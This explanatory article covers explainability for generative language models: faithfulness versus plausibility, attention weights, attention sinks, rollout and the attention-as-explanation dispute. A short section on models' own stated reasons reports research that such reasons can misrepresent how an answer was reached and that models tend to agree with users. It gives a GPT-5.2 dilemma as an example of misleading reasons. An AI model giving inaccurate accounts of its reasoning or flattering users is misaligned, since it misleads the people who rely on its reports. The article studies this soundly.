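# Feature importance and attention as explanations of what generative models produce, and how reliable they are

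## What it means to explain a generated output

Explainable AI is the field that develops ways to show how an AI system arrived at a result. Many of its methods come from systems that give one answer per input, such as a spam filter that labels a message or a credit model that accepts or rejects an applicant. The explanation shows which parts of the input led to the decision. A generative model produces a text or an image instead, and people use two kinds of tool to find out which parts of its input were responsible. Attention weights are numbers that the model computes as it runs to set how much of each word's information enters the next stage of the calculation. Software calculates feature-importance scores from outside the model or after it has run, by altering the input or tracing the calculation backwards and recording how the output responds.

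### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and different models split text differently. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Rare words break into pieces. In John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). OpenAI also notes that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can each get a different token.

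A retailer might ask a model to write an email subject line for Ana, 34, who bought running shoes, offering her 20% off until Sunday. The model might write "Ana, your next run is 20% off until Sunday".

The model produces that line one token at a time. It takes in the brief as a sequence of tokens and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes first in the answer. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "Ana", the model runs again on the brief plus "Ana" and calculates new probabilities for the next token. By the time the line reads "Ana, your next", the candidates might include "run" at 0.40, "pair" at 0.30 and "adventure" at 0.05, with the remaining 0.25 spread over all other tokens. The loop stops when the model produces a token that marks the end. The tokens already written are called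 the generated prefix, and the model reads them as input just as it reads the brief.

Write $b$ for the brief and $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ for the tokens of the line in order. The probability of the whole line is then the product of the probabilities at each step, where each step depends on the brief and on the tokens already written:

$$P(\text{line}\mid b)=P(w_1\mid b)\times P(w_2\mid b, w_1)\times\cdots\times P(w_n\mid b, w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

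An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.04, the product of the three. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The model learns these probabilities in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to raise the probability of the actual next token in the training text, averaged over all positions.

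Diffusion models, which include many image generators and a few language models, start from noise or fully masked text and refine the whole output over many steps. They therefore have no natural "next token" to explain.

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) contrasts a generated output, which contains many decisions, with a classifier's label, which is a single decision. For example, the model put Ana's name first and wrote "run" where "pair" was nearly as likely. Anyone who asks for an explanation of the line has to say which of these decisions they want explained.

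### What "why did it write that?" can mean

A marketer who asks for an explanation of Ana's line may want to know which words of the brief mattered, for example whether "run" would have appeared if the brief had left out the running shoes. The question can also be about training, such as where the model picked up the habit of opening with a first name. The marketer's boss may instead want to know the firm's own purpose, including why the brief contained Ana's age at all. That last question has to be put to the people who wrote the brief, because the reason isn't inside the model.

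Importance scores and attention weights address only how the words in the prompt influenced the output. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) defines explainability for generative AI this way, as understanding how specific inputs, such as words in a prompt, influence the outputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also covers training examples and the model's internal components, with separate scores for each. Madsen and colleagues want a model to reveal which training texts resemble its output, but they note that a text can resemble the output without having influenced it. Showing that a particular text caused an output would require estimating what a model trained without that text would have written.

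Schneider lists reasons why people want explanations of generated content. The list is not about marketing, but it applies fairly well to the retailer. People steer these models through instructions, so they need to know which instruction to change when a subject line is too pushy. They also need to catch mistakes. A subject line that promises 30% off when the brief allows 20% is an expensive error, and it helps to know whether the figure came from the input. Finally, somebody has to account for the result, for instance when Ana asks whether her age shaped the email she got.

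A feature is any part of the input that can contribute to an output, such as a word, a sentence, or a customer attribute like age. An importance score, which researchers often call an attribution, measures how much a feature contributed to a target score, the number the analyst wants to explain. For Ana's line, the target score could be the log-probability of "run" at its place or of the entire line.

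Suppose the probability of "run" drops from 0.40 to 0.10 when someone deletes "running shoes" from the brief. One simple importance score for those two words is the drop in log-probability, $\ln 0.40-\ln 0.10$, or about 1.4. The same deletion might barely change the probability of "Sunday", so the score for that target would be close to zero.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until the analyst states the target and which features can receive credit. The ambiguity arises because a generated token is an output at one step and an input at the next. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is what made "noir" likely, the prefix "Le chien est" deserves a high score because it helps to predict that token. If the question is where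 the meaning of "noir" came from, the answer should be the English word "black". Both answers are correct, but charts of their scores would look quite different.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince every reader and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

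Suppose the retailer's model writes "your next run" to every customer in their thirties, whatever they bought. Ana would have received the same words if she had bought a kettle. A chart that highlights "running shoes" in the brief would therefore be unfaithful, though nearly everyone in the marketing department would find it plausible. The faithful chart would highlight "34", Ana's age, even though that would look like an error.

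People therefore cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, even when raters believe they are judging faithfulness. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, give the same warning about studies that compare attention weights with words that human annotators marked as important, since agreement between the two also measures plausibility.

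An explanation can be useful without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

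The same paper argues that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's calculation, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. The paper therefore proposes asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. That standard suits a retailer, who only needs explanations that hold for subject lines from one model. The paper leaves open how to measure "enough", and anyone who wants to rely on an explanation needs that threshold.

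### One output, or the model in general

An explanation can cover a single output, such as why the model wrote "run" to Ana, or the model's general behavior, such as mentioning sport more often to younger customers. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report for industry and public authorities, calls the first local explainability and the second global explainability.

Evidence about how the model behaves in general may not explain a single email, or vice versa. The model might respond to age across thousands of emails, yet Ana's age might have made no difference to hers because "running shoes" had already made "run" very likely. A high score for "34" in her email is one observation, so it cannot establish a pattern. Someone handling Ana's complaint needs an explanation of her email, while an auditor who suspects the firm of treating age groups differently needs to examine many emails to describe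 the model's general behavior.

### Reasons the model writes when asked

The marketer could also ask the model, "Why did you write that?" It will give a fluent reply, perhaps that the subject line mentions running because Ana bought running shoes. But the model generates this reply the same way it generated the subject line, by calculating one probable token after another, this time from the brief, the subject line and the question. In the invented case where only Ana's age mattered, the model could generate exactly the same reply, and it would be false.

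The step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer raises the same doubt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks whether this text shows the steps the model actually took, or whether the model is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that a model explaining its answer has no access to the process that generated that answer. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, and models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which makes their reasons more welcome but not more accurate.

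Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic, and they have measurements. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input. They gave 18 models short profiles and a two-way question about each, such as whether a patient has heart disease or how a bank's marketing campaign turned out, and collected answers with reasons. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a profile that differed in one or two details, once without the reasons and once with them. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

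$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with reasons}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.76, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.30, or 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, so every model's reasons were informative. A model's own reasons also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge, which directly contradicts Herrewijnen's group. But the reasons could also match the answers without any introspection, because the same training shaped both.

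Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given a moral dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

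*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's explanations against its own behaviour. The model first classifies a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. It then tries to change its classification by editing the text as little as possible, and classifies the edited version. If the classification flips, the edit changed something that the model's decision depends on. Across ten openly available models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, the share of edits that flipped the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

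In one variation of that experiment, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful. When the researchers told the models to name the key evidence first and then edit it, the edits matched human judgements of the important words more closely but flipped the verdict less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that users should test a model's explanations of itself rather than assume they are reliable.

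Both experiments used two-way choices, where a change of answer is easy to see. Ana's subject line is free text, so a meaningful change is harder to identify. The retailer can delete the running shoes from the brief and have the model write the line again, but the wording may vary between runs of the same brief, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even a missing comma can change what a model produces. A fair check would need many runs with the shoes and many without, and the retailer would have to decide beforehand what counts as a different line.

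## How attention weights are computed and what they leave out

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already calculates them every time it generates a token. They are also easy to display, since software can shade each word of the retailer's brief according to its weight. The shading looks like a record of which words the model used to produce "run", but whether it is one depends on what the weights do in the calculation.

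Most language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents every token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it in a series of layers. After the last layer, it turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Attention is the step within each layer that carries information from one position to another.

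### One attention head

A layer contains several attention heads, which all perform the same calculation with different learned numbers. Suppose the model has written "Ana, your next" and is about to pick another token. At every position, a head multiplies the token's vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. The head matches the query at "next" against the keys of all the tokens so far, like a search request against labels. The value vectors hold the information the head passes on.

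The head compares the query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into attention weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. With $q$ for the query at the current position, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the key and value vector of token $j$, the weight $\alpha_j$ and the head's output are:

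$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the same calculation for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and value vectors stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose the head can attend to only three tokens, and the dot products are 14.3 for the first token of the prompt, 8.8 for "Sunday" and 0 for "running". The keys have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, so the dot products are divided by 8, the square root of 64, which gives about 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Raising $e$ to those powers gives about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without the division by 8, the first token would have received more than 99% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues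 added this division because they suspected that very large dot products leave softmax almost unresponsive to small changes, which makes training harder.

During training, the model receives the whole text at once, including the tokens it should learn to predict. Causal masking restricts each position to itself and earlier positions by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

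### Many heads, and a path around them

The original transformer has eight heads per layer. Each layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The standard version of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words rather than writing new text token by token, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a brief of 50 tokens, its 144 heads each compute 50 weights for a single position, or 7,200 in total. A single chart of attention weights therefore shows either one head or an average over many.

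A chart of attention weights also leaves out the residual path and the rescaling step. The layer adds the attention output to the vector $x$ already at the position, giving $x+\text{attention}(x)$, and then rescales the sum. The unchanged $x$ is the residual path, which carries each token's own information past the attention heads, whatever weights they assign. Even if every head at "running" gave "running" itself a weight of zero, most of what the model had stored there could still reach the next layer.

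A feed-forward network follows attention and transforms the vector at each position separately. In the original model, it expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, then shrinks it back to 512. This network can amplify or suppress the information that attention has just brought in, and the attention weights do not reflect this.

### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. How much a token adds to the sum therefore depends on the length of its value vector as well as on the weight. The three tokens from the example might have these lengths:

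| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "Sunday" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "running" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Ranking the tokens by weight exactly reverses their order by contribution, so the token with the largest weight contributes least. A marketer who relied on a chart of the weights would focus on the wrong part of the brief.

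In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose norm-based analysis, which uses the length (norm) of a vector instead of the attention weight alone. They apply the matrix that follows the attention heads to each value vector, multiply the result by its attention weight and record the length.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the separator, a marker placed between two passages, and that changing the separator's weight hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those large weights were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and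 −1 means one reverses the other. The large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out, so the separator contributed little.

The reversal in the table is an extreme case. For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were practically unrelated (correlation −0.06), and within a typical head the lengths varied by about 22% around their average. If a head gives one ordinary word ten times the weight of another, the first will usually contribute more to its output. But in the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times the length of the shortest, so the word with less weight can still contribute more. Frequent words also had shorter vectors in BERT, but their weights showed no such pattern, so a chart of weights would tend to overstate the contribution of words like "the".

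Norm-based analysis also worked on a German-to-English translation system, which generates text. Kobayashi and colleagues used it to match each English word with its German source, and the results were closer to the human reference than those from the weights alone. The method still covers only one attention step at a time, and it measures each contribution's length but not its direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions would both look important, even though they cancel each other in the sum.

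### Positions that hold many tokens

An attention chart labels each weight with a word, but above the first layer the weight applies to the vector at that word's position, which already contains information that earlier layers collected from other tokens. A large weight on "shoes" in layer 10 could reflect a discount mentioned elsewhere in the text, if an earlier layer had copied that information to the position of "shoes".

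In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an input would change a result, to attribute a share of each position's vector to each input token. The median share from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

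Each position's own token was usually still the largest single contributor to its vector, although in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions. Brunner and colleagues also used a simple learned transformation to recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. So the label "shoes" is accurate about where the vector came from, but it describes only a small part of the vector's contents. In BERT, most of the mixing was with nearby words, so the chart is less misleading than one would expect from the 10.7%, and a phrase such as "running shoes" may be a safer unit to interpret than either of its words.

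### Different weights, same output

Suppose the value vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number in both cases, so the difference cannot affect its computation.

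Brunner and colleagues prove that, for long inputs, different sets of attention weights can normally give the same output. If the input has more tokens than each value vector has entries, some value vectors are combinations of others, and weight can move between them without changing the output. Because attention weights must also be positive and add up to 1, the input needs at least two more tokens than each vector has entries. Apart from special cases, infinitely many sets of weights then give the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries. Ana's brief alone might stay below such a limit, but it would exceed it with brand guidelines and a product list attached.

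Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the small example, both sets of weights reduce to the same effective weights, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These still produce 2, since $0.14\times1+0.29\times2+0.43\times3\approx2$. But they add up to 0.86 rather than 1, so they are no longer shares of a whole, and in other cases some effective weights are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

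On BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts grew longer. Raw attention peaked on the separator in the middle layers, but effective attention did not, which fits the finding by Kobayashi's group that the separator contributes little.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof covers only the second half of the calculation, where weights meet value vectors. The weights are computed from queries and keys, and a head cannot produce every possible set of them. With this limit included, the paper finds that the size of the key vectors largely determines whether the weights are unique. The objection narrows the range of alternative weights, but the ineffective part of the weights still doesn't affect the output, so some of the shading in an attention chart may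 show differences that had no consequences.

### No minus sign

Softmax can only produce positive numbers, so an attention weight cannot show whether a token made an output more or less likely. Suppose the retailer's brief includes the instruction "do not use the word adventure". A head might give "adventure" a large weight because the instruction matters, and this would make the word less likely to appear in the subject line. The chart would highlight "adventure" just as it would if the brief had made the model more likely to use it.

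In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues measured how often the feature with the largest weight works against the model's answer instead of supporting it. They removed that feature and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should fall if the feature had supported the answer, so they counted a rise as a violation.

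For raw attention weights, the violation rate was 31% on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about pictures. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Including the length of the vectors, as Kobayashi's group does, did not help much, because lengths, like attention weights, are always positive.

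The test covered systems that pick an answer to a question about an image, some of them transformers, and text classifiers built on older designs. None of these models wrote text. The test also depends on removing a feature, which can produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing features to reduce this risk. The exact rates may not carry over to a model that writes subject lines, but if it uses softmax attention, its weights will also lack a sign because they are computed in the same way. In the same experiments, violations became more frequent as the researchers added layers to the classifiers, and current generators have many more layers.

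### Attention sinks

Many transformers give a large part of their attention to an attention sink, a token that has almost nothing to do with the text. In a generator, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

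Attention sinks are usually explained by softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to what that head does. A head that reacts only to apostrophes, for example, must still distribute its full weight when there is no apostrophe. Spreading that weight over ordinary words would add an average of their value vectors to the calculation, whereas putting nearly all of it on a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing. The first row of the table shows a sink, with a weight of 0.6 and a contribution of 0.03.

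Causal masking makes the first token a convenient target for attention. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later position can draw on the first token, which itself receives no information from any other token.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax transformer must form attention sinks to solve one kind of artificial task. Each input starts with an empty token, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens since the start, including the trigger itself. Everywhere else it must output zero.

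If a single-layer model puts noticeable weight on an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero, that token's value vector must be close to zero, since the proof rules out several tokens cancelling each other. But at the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens using the same value vectors, which is impossible if they are all close to zero. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, which carries no content.

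The theorem applies to softmax attention models whose worst error on the task is close to zero. For almost all inputs, a single-layer model must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must do so at some position. In Ran-Milo's experiments, a four-layer model with four heads per layer learned the task, and one of its heads had no sink. A version of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 solved the task without any sink, which suggests that this requirement causes the sinks.

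Real models do not perform the exact trigger task, so the theorem cannot show that their sinks are unavoidable. But other researchers have examined individual heads that behave similarly. One in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. Another, in Meta's Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code but puts its weight on the first token when processing Wikipedia text. These examples make Ran-Milo's account plausible for at least some sinks.

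In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In eight of its twelve layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. The figure stayed at 56% when the researchers deleted the information about which token stood there, but dropped to 2% when they replaced the signal that marks the position as the first. The sink therefore depends on the position rather than the word. If a brief for GPT-2 began with "Ana", a chart of attention would highlight her name, but it would highlight "Discount" just as strongly in the same place. Other models have sinks without the components that produce this one, so there seems to be no single mechanism.

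Sinks also appear where the softmax explanation would not predict them. Ran-Milo mentions Mamba models, which process text without softmax attention, as an example of a design without sinks. However, *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports sinks in Mamba, using attention-like weights derived from the model's calculations. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only softmax, but the sum-to-one rule may not be the only cause of sinks. Diffusion language models also have sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how these move between positions during generation, often onto blanks or masked tokens.

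In the example with three tokens, the order would still be wrong if an analyst deleted the first token from the chart and rescaled the remaining weights, because "Sunday" would have 0.75 and "running" 0.25. The sink also may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that finds general information about the input stored in the sink, where it influences what the model writes. The model also relies on the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that models processing a continuous stream of text broke down when software removed the first few tokens from memory.

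Developers have tried to redirect the weight to where it does less harm. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the phenomenon, reports that a small model trained with an extra token for this purpose did concentrate attention on it. The Chinese developer MiniMax had less success with a learned sink in a newer design. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token still attracted substantial attention in several heads, and the company left the sink out of its final model. Attention charts for current generators are likely to contain sinks.

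### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to repair the mixing problem. Instead of reading the weights of one layer, they trace them through all the layers back to the input tokens. Their first method, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the attention weights of all heads in a layer, which gives one table $W$ per layer, with a row for each position and a column for each position it draws on.
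2. Account for the residual path by mixing this table half and half with one in which every position draws only on itself: $A=0.5W+0.5I$.
3. Multiply the tables of all layers, from the last back to the first.

Take a model with two layers and two tokens. In the first layer, the second position gives weights of 0.4 to the first token and 0.6 to itself. In the second layer, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first position can draw only on itself. Step two gives $A_1$ and $A_2$, and step three multiplies them:

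$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.52&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row of the product is the result for the second position. Raw attention in the last layer assigns the first token a weight of 0.8, but rollout gives the two tokens nearly equal weights, 0.52 and 0.48.

The second method, attention flow, treats the numbers in $A_1$ and $A_2$ as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from a position back to each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the numbers along the route. In the example, 0.6 can reach either token, so flow ranks them equally. Flow needs much more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about four for rollout and about sixteen for flow. *AtMan*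 (2023), which develops a rival method for generators, rejected flow as too demanding for large language models.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the prediction changed and compared these changes with the attention scores. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

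That apparently large improvement did not carry over to DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT. On film reviews, the correlation with gradient-based scores was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) also found little agreement between rollout on DistilBERT and five other explanation methods across five datasets. They add that such correlations cannot show which method is right, since the other methods disagree among themselves. The poor result for DistilBERT is therefore weaker evidence, as is the good result for the small model to the extent that it rests on agreement with another method.

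Both experiments used models that read the whole text at once. For generators, Abnar and Zuidema warn that causal masking biases rollout and flow towards the first tokens, because more positions can attend to them. In the two-token example, a third layer with the same weights as the second would raise the first token's share from 0.52 to 0.71. A sink increases this bias. If every position gives half its attention to the first token in each layer, step two halves that to a quarter, and each multiplication leaves the other tokens with only three-quarters of the credit they had. After twelve layers, the first token holds about 97% of the credit, leaving 3% for everything the retailer wrote in the brief. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can reach, but that would not remove a sink.

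*AtMan* tried rollout on a generator that handles text and images and found large artefacts at the last two sections of an image, probably also because of the causal mask. On a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout reached an average precision of 23, against 74 for the paper's own method. Precision compares the highlighted parts with parts that people labelled as correct, so the gap partly reflects a difference in plausibility.

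Rollout accounts for mixing and, roughly, for the residual path. It leaves out the length of the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and whether each effect is positive or negative. It also assumes the equal split in step two, which may not match the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could pass information on, rather than of what happens to the model's internal vectors.

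Rollout also has no target score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout produces the same map for an image classifier whichever answer the analyst asks about. Raw attention in a generator has the same limitation, because the model calculates its weights at "next" once and derives every token's probability from the result. A marketer who wants to know why "run" ranked above "pair" would get the same chart for both words.

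## The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had offered attention weights as explanations for years before anyone formally tested whether they work as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported the first such test they knew of. Their negative answer started a dispute that lasted several years. Most of the dispute concerned small text classifiers, which are simpler than the transformers described above and do not generate text.

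### Two conditions for an explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They also argued that different weights should lead to a different prediction, because otherwise two sets of weights could highlight different words and be equally valid explanations of the same result. In their experiments, attention met neither condition consistently, and they concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

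Most of the experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and stores a vector, the hidden state, at every position. Each hidden state can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives every position a weight, adds up the weighted hidden states and passes the sum to a final layer, which picks the answer. Each text therefore has only one set of weights, which makes the question easier to test than with BERT's 144 heads. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes. Jain and Wallace left translation and other tasks that produce text for later work.

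To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on leave-one-out, which deletes a single word and records how much the prediction changes. They measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%.

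The table gives the average τ for three tasks, with a separate figure for each of the two answers the model could choose:

| Task | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Simpler network, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
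| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

The simpler network in the last column processes each word separately before attention averages the results, and its attention weights match the gradients much more closely. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing causes the difference. Mixing affects the BiLSTM's hidden states much as it affects BERT's upper layers.

τ counts every pair of words, including pairs where neither word matters and the order is close to random. Jain and Wallace admit that this noise may lower the correlations. But it should lower them for every comparison, and gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention on nearly every task, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace also admit that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the true importance of a word, and that there is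 no objective standard for how high the correlation should be. Attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

For the second condition, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts this change was tiny, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping a text classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value.

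Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM put much of its attention on "waste" and scored the review at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and still gave a score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so a chart that highlights "waste" is misleading even though it looks right.

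The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves. Attention may therefore be easier to trust when the evidence is concentrated in a few words.

### Deleting the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention against an easier standard, asking only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the attention layer's output. They ignored how those hidden states relate to the original words. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

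The main results come from a recurrent model whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences. Serrano and Smith compared deleting the most heavily weighted sentence with deleting another at random. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, deleting the top sentence changed the model's decision but deleting the random one did not. The reverse happened in at most a few percent of texts, so large weights carry some information. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither deletion changed the decision. The evidence for a rating may be spread over several sentences, any of which is enough. Serrano and Smith nevertheless found the result surprising, because the texts typically had ten sentences or fewer.

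They also deleted attention weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few deletions. Ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight worked better than ranking them by size. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between positions, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the size ranking did. In ten of those models, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts.

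Some recurrent models that attended to single words kept their decision until nearly all the attention weights were removed. Models without any mixing changed their decision much sooner, and their attention ranking was about as good as the gradient ranking, or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. Serrano and Smith conclude, more mildly than Jain and Wallace, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and that nobody should treat it as the justification for a decision.

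### An explanation, or the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, call the correlation results convincing but object to the experiments that altered the attention weights.

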